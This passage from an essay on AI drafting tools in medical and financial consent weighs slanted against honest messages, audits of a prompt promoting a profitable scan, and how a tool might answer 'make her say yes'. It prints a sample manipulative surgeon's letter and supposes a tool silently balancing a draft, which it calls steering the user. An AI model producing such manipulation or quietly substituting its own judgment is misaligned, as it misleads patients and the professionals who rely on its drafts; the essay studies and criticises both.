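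The case for slanting the message is strongest if she won't explain. On these figures, if a slanted message persuaded 10 more of every 100 people who refuse, 8 or 9 more would live. Anyone who insists on fair wording has to accept those deaths or allow an exception. Yeo's conditions for using a one-sided figure would allow an exception if no honest method worked as well.

But the 10 extra patients are a guess, and an honest message is already alarming here. A doctor loses little persuasive force by writing that 90 of every 100 people who refuse will die, urging the patient to accept and offering to call her tonight. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts were also among the most effective means of persuasion. If a trial showed that slanted messages saved lives that the best honest ones didn't, the objection to slanting would be much harder to defend.

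Even then, an exception that a doctor makes for one patient is safer than one in a standing prompt, because the prompt would apply to every refusal in the hospital, including those by patients who understood the choice.

### Fear and hope that the facts support

In 2004 Richard Doll and colleagues published a 50-year study of British doctors. Cigarette smokers died about ten years younger, on average, than people who had never smoked. Smokers who stopped at 50 gained about six years.

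A message that tells a 50-year-old smoker only about the ten lost years is accurate and frightening. It passes the feeling test because the danger is real. It may well fail the reversal test, since some people will act on a loss but ignore the matching gain. Failing it isn't a good reason to drop the warning, because the warning is true and most smokers say they want to stop. The real fault, which the omission test catches, is that the message leaves out the six years she could still gain, her best reason to stop now.

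Suppose the AI tool also finds the age of the patient's daughter in the records and adds, "Your daughter is nine. Don't you want to see her grow up?" If the patient had raised this worry herself, the doctor could easily explain why the line is there. If she hadn't, the doctor would have to admit that software searched her file for something that would upset her. Few doctors would want to write that, although the danger to the patient is the same in both cases.

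A draft can also mislead by giving too much hope. Half of people with a certain advanced cancer die within eight months, and one in ten live for more than three years. A draft that says only "Some people live for years with this" is true but fails the omission and feeling tests. If the patient has said that she doesn't want to hear numbers, however, the softer wording serves her goal, and the UK Supreme Court accepted in *Montgomery* that a patient may choose not to hear about risks.

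The answer depends on whether she has a decision to make. If she is choosing between more chemotherapy and going home, the eight months matter a great deal. The doctor could write, "There are figures for how long people usually live with this, and they might affect what you decide about chemotherapy. Would you like to know them?"

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson would let patients tell an AI system how directly they want to hear about a diagnosis. They also suggest that the system could learn a patient's style from her behavior. Her stated wish is a good reason to withhold a number, but an inference from her behavior is a poor one, because if the software wrongly concluded that she avoids bad news, she might never find out what it had kept from her.

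### A client who asks for a push

The pension client writes to the adviser, "I've been putting this off for a year. Don't let me wriggle out of it." A letter that reminds the client of this request and sets a deadline applies pressure, which some philosophers count as manipulation. The letter would also fail the reversal test, because the client wants wording that will keep them from wavering. But the adviser could disclose the reason for the pressure without embarrassment, since the client asked for it.

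The client has asked for a push to decide, which isn't necessarily a push towards one product. If they have already compared the two options and chosen the annuity, the adviser can fairly press them to sign the form. Otherwise the letter should press them to choose by Friday and set out what each option would pay. An adviser who earns a yearly fee from the fund may be tempted to read the request as permission to push the fund. The client's permission to press them ends if they write back with second thoughts.

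### An instruction to promote a profitable scan

A hospital sells a heart scan for 300. Of every 1,000 people who have it, 5 learn of a treatable problem and 80 get a false alarm. The hospital adds a line to its standing prompt: "Where suitable, encourage the patient to book a heart scan."

Each letter could give the price and both figures, and still end with a friendly suggestion to book. A nurse who reviewed one would find little to correct. But suppose the hospital sends 10,000 letters and bookings rise from 2,000 to 3,000. It earns another 300,000, while the extra scans find 5 treatable problems and cause 80 false alarms. Some of the extra patients will be glad they went, but the hospital chose the aim before anyone knew what a particular patient wanted. The instruction therefore fails the goal test, even if every letter passes the other four tests.

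One check is to compare the scan with something equally useful that earns the hospital nothing. If the prompt promotes the scan but not a free blood pressure check, money is the most likely explanation. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson recommend monitoring AI systems for patterns in the order of options, the emphasis and the follow-up questions. Monitoring could show that the scan keeps coming up in replies about knee pain. They also want independent auditors, which matters here because the hospital profits from the promotion an audit might stop.

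### Rewriting the surgeon's message

Asked to "help her say yes", an AI tool might produce this:

> Good news! You are a great candidate for this operation, and 90 of every 100 patients come through it. Imagine walking your dog again this spring. Without the operation, you could end up sleeping in a chair. We have been through a lot together in six years, and I would not let you down now. I have reserved the 14th for you. Just reply YES.

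The surgeon could send this instead:

> I recommend this operation. Of every 100 people who have it, 90 survive and 10 die. I still think it is your best option, because without it I expect your breathing to keep getting worse over the next two years. About 20 in 100 people with your condition eventually have to sleep in a chair. You told me you miss walking your dog. Most people who survive the operation can manage a walk after about three months, but the first six weeks are hard. The main alternative is medication, which avoids the risks of surgery but would probably only slow the decline. Some people in your position choose medication, and I will look after you just as carefully if you do. What worries you most about the operation? I can hold the 14th until the end of next week, and you can call me before then.

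| Steering version | Change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Good news!" | An open recommendation | She can question an opinion, but the greeting tells her how to feel before she has any facts |
| 90 come through | Both figures | She doesn't have to work out the deaths, and neither frame stands alone |
| Walking the dog this spring | Her own wish, with a realistic recovery time | The hope now matches the facts |
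| "You could end up sleeping in a chair" | 20 in 100 | "Could" is true of a tiny risk and of a near certainty |
| "I would not let you down now" | A promise of equal care | The original makes refusing feel disloyal |
| No alternative | Medication, with its main drawback | She can't weigh an option she hasn't heard of |
| "Just reply YES" | A question and time to think | Saying no, or asking for more information, is now as easy as agreeing |

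The new message still tries to persuade her, and its first sentence may influence her more than anything in the original. A patient who usually defers to doctors might do better with the figures first and the recommendation last. The new message is also more than twice as long as the original, so some patients will skim it. The surgeon can check whether it worked by asking her to explain her decision in her own words, another of the measures that Allen, Levy and Wilkinson propose.

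The original request didn't include the 20 in 100 figure, the recovery time or what the patient had said about her dog, so someone had to supply them. If the AI tool doesn't have a figure, it should leave a marked gap, because a plausible invented number is harder to notice than a blank.

### What the tool should do when asked to "make her say yes"

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document now centers on five values: models should stay true to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional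 norms. The patient is clearly affected by the draft, and informed consent rules are among medicine's central norms.

OpenAI's broadest commitments also extend beyond users. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company promised not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who closely compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that these "red-line" principles haven't changed. They appear beside a ban on mass surveillance, so OpenAI may have had harms on a larger scale in mind than a single surgeon's letter. A standing prompt that slanted thousands of letters would be closer to the harm they describe.

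Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, requires Claude itself to be non-deceptive and non-manipulative. Anthropic also expects Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, who wouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. But it doesn't treat persuasive writing as dishonest when a user has asked for it. An accurate but slanted letter is hard to judge under these rules, because the surgeon knows the draft is persuasive writing while the patient takes it for straightforward advice.

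The tool could refuse, but the surgeon could then reword the request or write a slanted message by hand. The request may also be innocent, since the patient may already have said that she wants the operation and needs help with her fear. OpenAI gives a more general reason for caution, which is that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

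The reasons to comply are that the surgeon is licensed, knows the patient and will read the draft. But Biro's experiment suggests that reading the draft is a weak safeguard, and a surgeon who asked for a persuasive message is unlikely to object to one.

A better response is to write a balanced draft that keeps the recommendation, with a note that only the surgeon sees:

> This draft differs from your request. It still recommends the operation, but I added the death rate and the alternative treatment, and left out any appeal to your history with the patient because that could make refusing feel disloyal. I marked two gaps for you to fill in.

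The note matters as much as the draft, because a tool that balanced the message without telling the surgeon would be steering the surgeon. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to pass off a weakened result as what the user wanted. The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. The warning is about users, but it also describes fairly well what the surgeon was about to do to the patient.

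A surgeon can still easily delete the death rate from the draft, but would at least be doing so knowingly. The tool should comply if the surgeon asks for a warmer tone, but if the surgeon tells it to hide the deaths, it should decline that part and keep helping with the rest. It should add a note only when the draft departs from the request, because staff would soon stop reading notes that came with every message.

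Standing prompts are harder to handle because the person who wrote the instruction isn't there to read a note. A hospital could have the tool record such conflicts for a team that includes someone with no stake in the revenue.

Published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' own rules. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed them 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, and GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are old, but a hospital can easily test a current one by typing "make her say yes" and reading the reply.

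### AI as an aid to consent

The patient could also use AI herself. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson compare agreeing to an operation with buying a house. A buyer looks at websites, talks to relatives and hires a lawyer, while the formal consent process often rests on one conversation with a doctor. They argue that people nearly always need such support, which they call scaffolding, to understand a complex choice and apply their values to it. They propose four steps:

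1. The doctor and the patient discuss her goals.
2. She talks to a clinically tested AI system at home, for as long as she likes.
3. The system reports what she asked and what she seems not to have understood.
4. The doctor reads the report, discusses the gaps with her and confirms her consent.

Patients often hold back questions they think are trivial. At home, the surgeon's patient could ask at midnight whether she will be able to lift her dog. She may also find it easier to say no when no doctor is waiting for an answer, and Allen, Levy and Wilkinson think refusals might increase. A hospital that judged the system by how many patients agreed would count those extra refusals as a failure.

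The system could steer her too. If it asks how much she values a long life before it mentions quality of life, the order may suggest which should matter more. She may trust the software too readily, and a company could design it to favor lucrative treatments. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson reply that doctors also have biases and financial pressures, and that AI is easier to inspect. An auditor can count how often a system gives survival figures without death figures, which nobody can do for thousands of doctors' private conversations. This is an advantage only if the vendor cooperates, and the Dutch researchers who studied Epic's drafting tool couldn't publish its prompts.

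An auditor can't treat a change in patients' choices as proof of steering, because better understanding should change some choices too. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson would also check whether choices match the values patients stated earlier, and whether patients remember the key facts later. These measures are better than counting agreements, but a system could still distort them. For example, a patient who has spent an hour answering questions about her dog may sincerely explain her decision in terms of her dog.

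For medical research, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that AI should be no more or less persuasive than the people who now ask for consent. They accept that this would be hard to measure, since enrollment also depends on things like how easy it is to get information. The standard may also be too low, since they note that human researchers may already use vivid images and emotional language.

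The last step relies on the doctor. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) warn that patients may click through the system without reading and that doctors may accept its result without checking. If both happened, the hospital would have a detailed record of a decision that nobody had properly discussed.

### Letting patients choose the style

Patients differ in how much persuasion they want from a doctor. In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the relationship:

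- paternalistic: the doctor judges what is best, and this overrides the patient's preferences
- informative: the doctor gives the facts, and the patient chooses by her own values
- interpretive: the doctor also helps her work out what she values and which treatment fits
- deliberative: the doctor acts like a friend or teacher, discusses what she ought to value and may try to persuade her, without coercion

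"Help her say yes" belongs to the paternalistic model. The rewritten message is mostly interpretive, because it ties the recommendation to something the patient said she wanted.

In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) propose that patients choose among these styles when they discuss their care with an AI model. Few doctors have the time or skill to switch between all four, but software can do it on request. To demonstrate, they had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. A drafting tool could also follow each patient's preference, giving one mainly figures and another a firm recommendation.

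The sample conversations show a problem with this idea. The paternalistic doctor recommended a mastectomy, while the deliberative doctor settled on a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and some tissue around it, followed by radiation. GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines too, and there was only one conversation in each style, so the difference may be chance. But a patient who chooses a style for its tone might unknowingly affect which treatment she ends up with. Long-term trials have found that women with tumors like the sample patient's live about as long after either treatment. In the lines that Zohny and colleagues print, the paternalistic doctor calls mastectomy the "most definitive" option without mentioning this, and so fails the omission test. Patients should get the same essential facts in every style unless they have asked not to.

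Zohny and colleagues worry that patients will choose a style that reinforces their habits. Someone with a mistaken belief may pick the informative style, in which nobody challenges it, and someone who defers to experts may pick one that encourages deference. Patients now encounter different approaches largely by chance, depending on which doctors they see. Zohny and colleagues don't think patients should have to rely on chance, which may be hardest on people who struggle with medical information. They suggest that software explain the drawbacks of each style. A patient could also ask for a "devil's advocate" that argues against her current choice, which would be a practical way to run the reversal test.

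The deliberative style carries the greatest risk of manipulation because it permits active persuasion. Zohny and colleagues say it isn't clear whether a model told to use this style would present facts selectively, and suggest that a second model could check the first. The AI judge in the DeepMind study often disagreed with human reviewers on difficult examples, so such a checker would probably miss many cases. It would have a better chance of catching them if it were given the instruction as well as the draft, because "90 of 100 patients survive" looks much more suspicious when the instruction was to "make her say yes".
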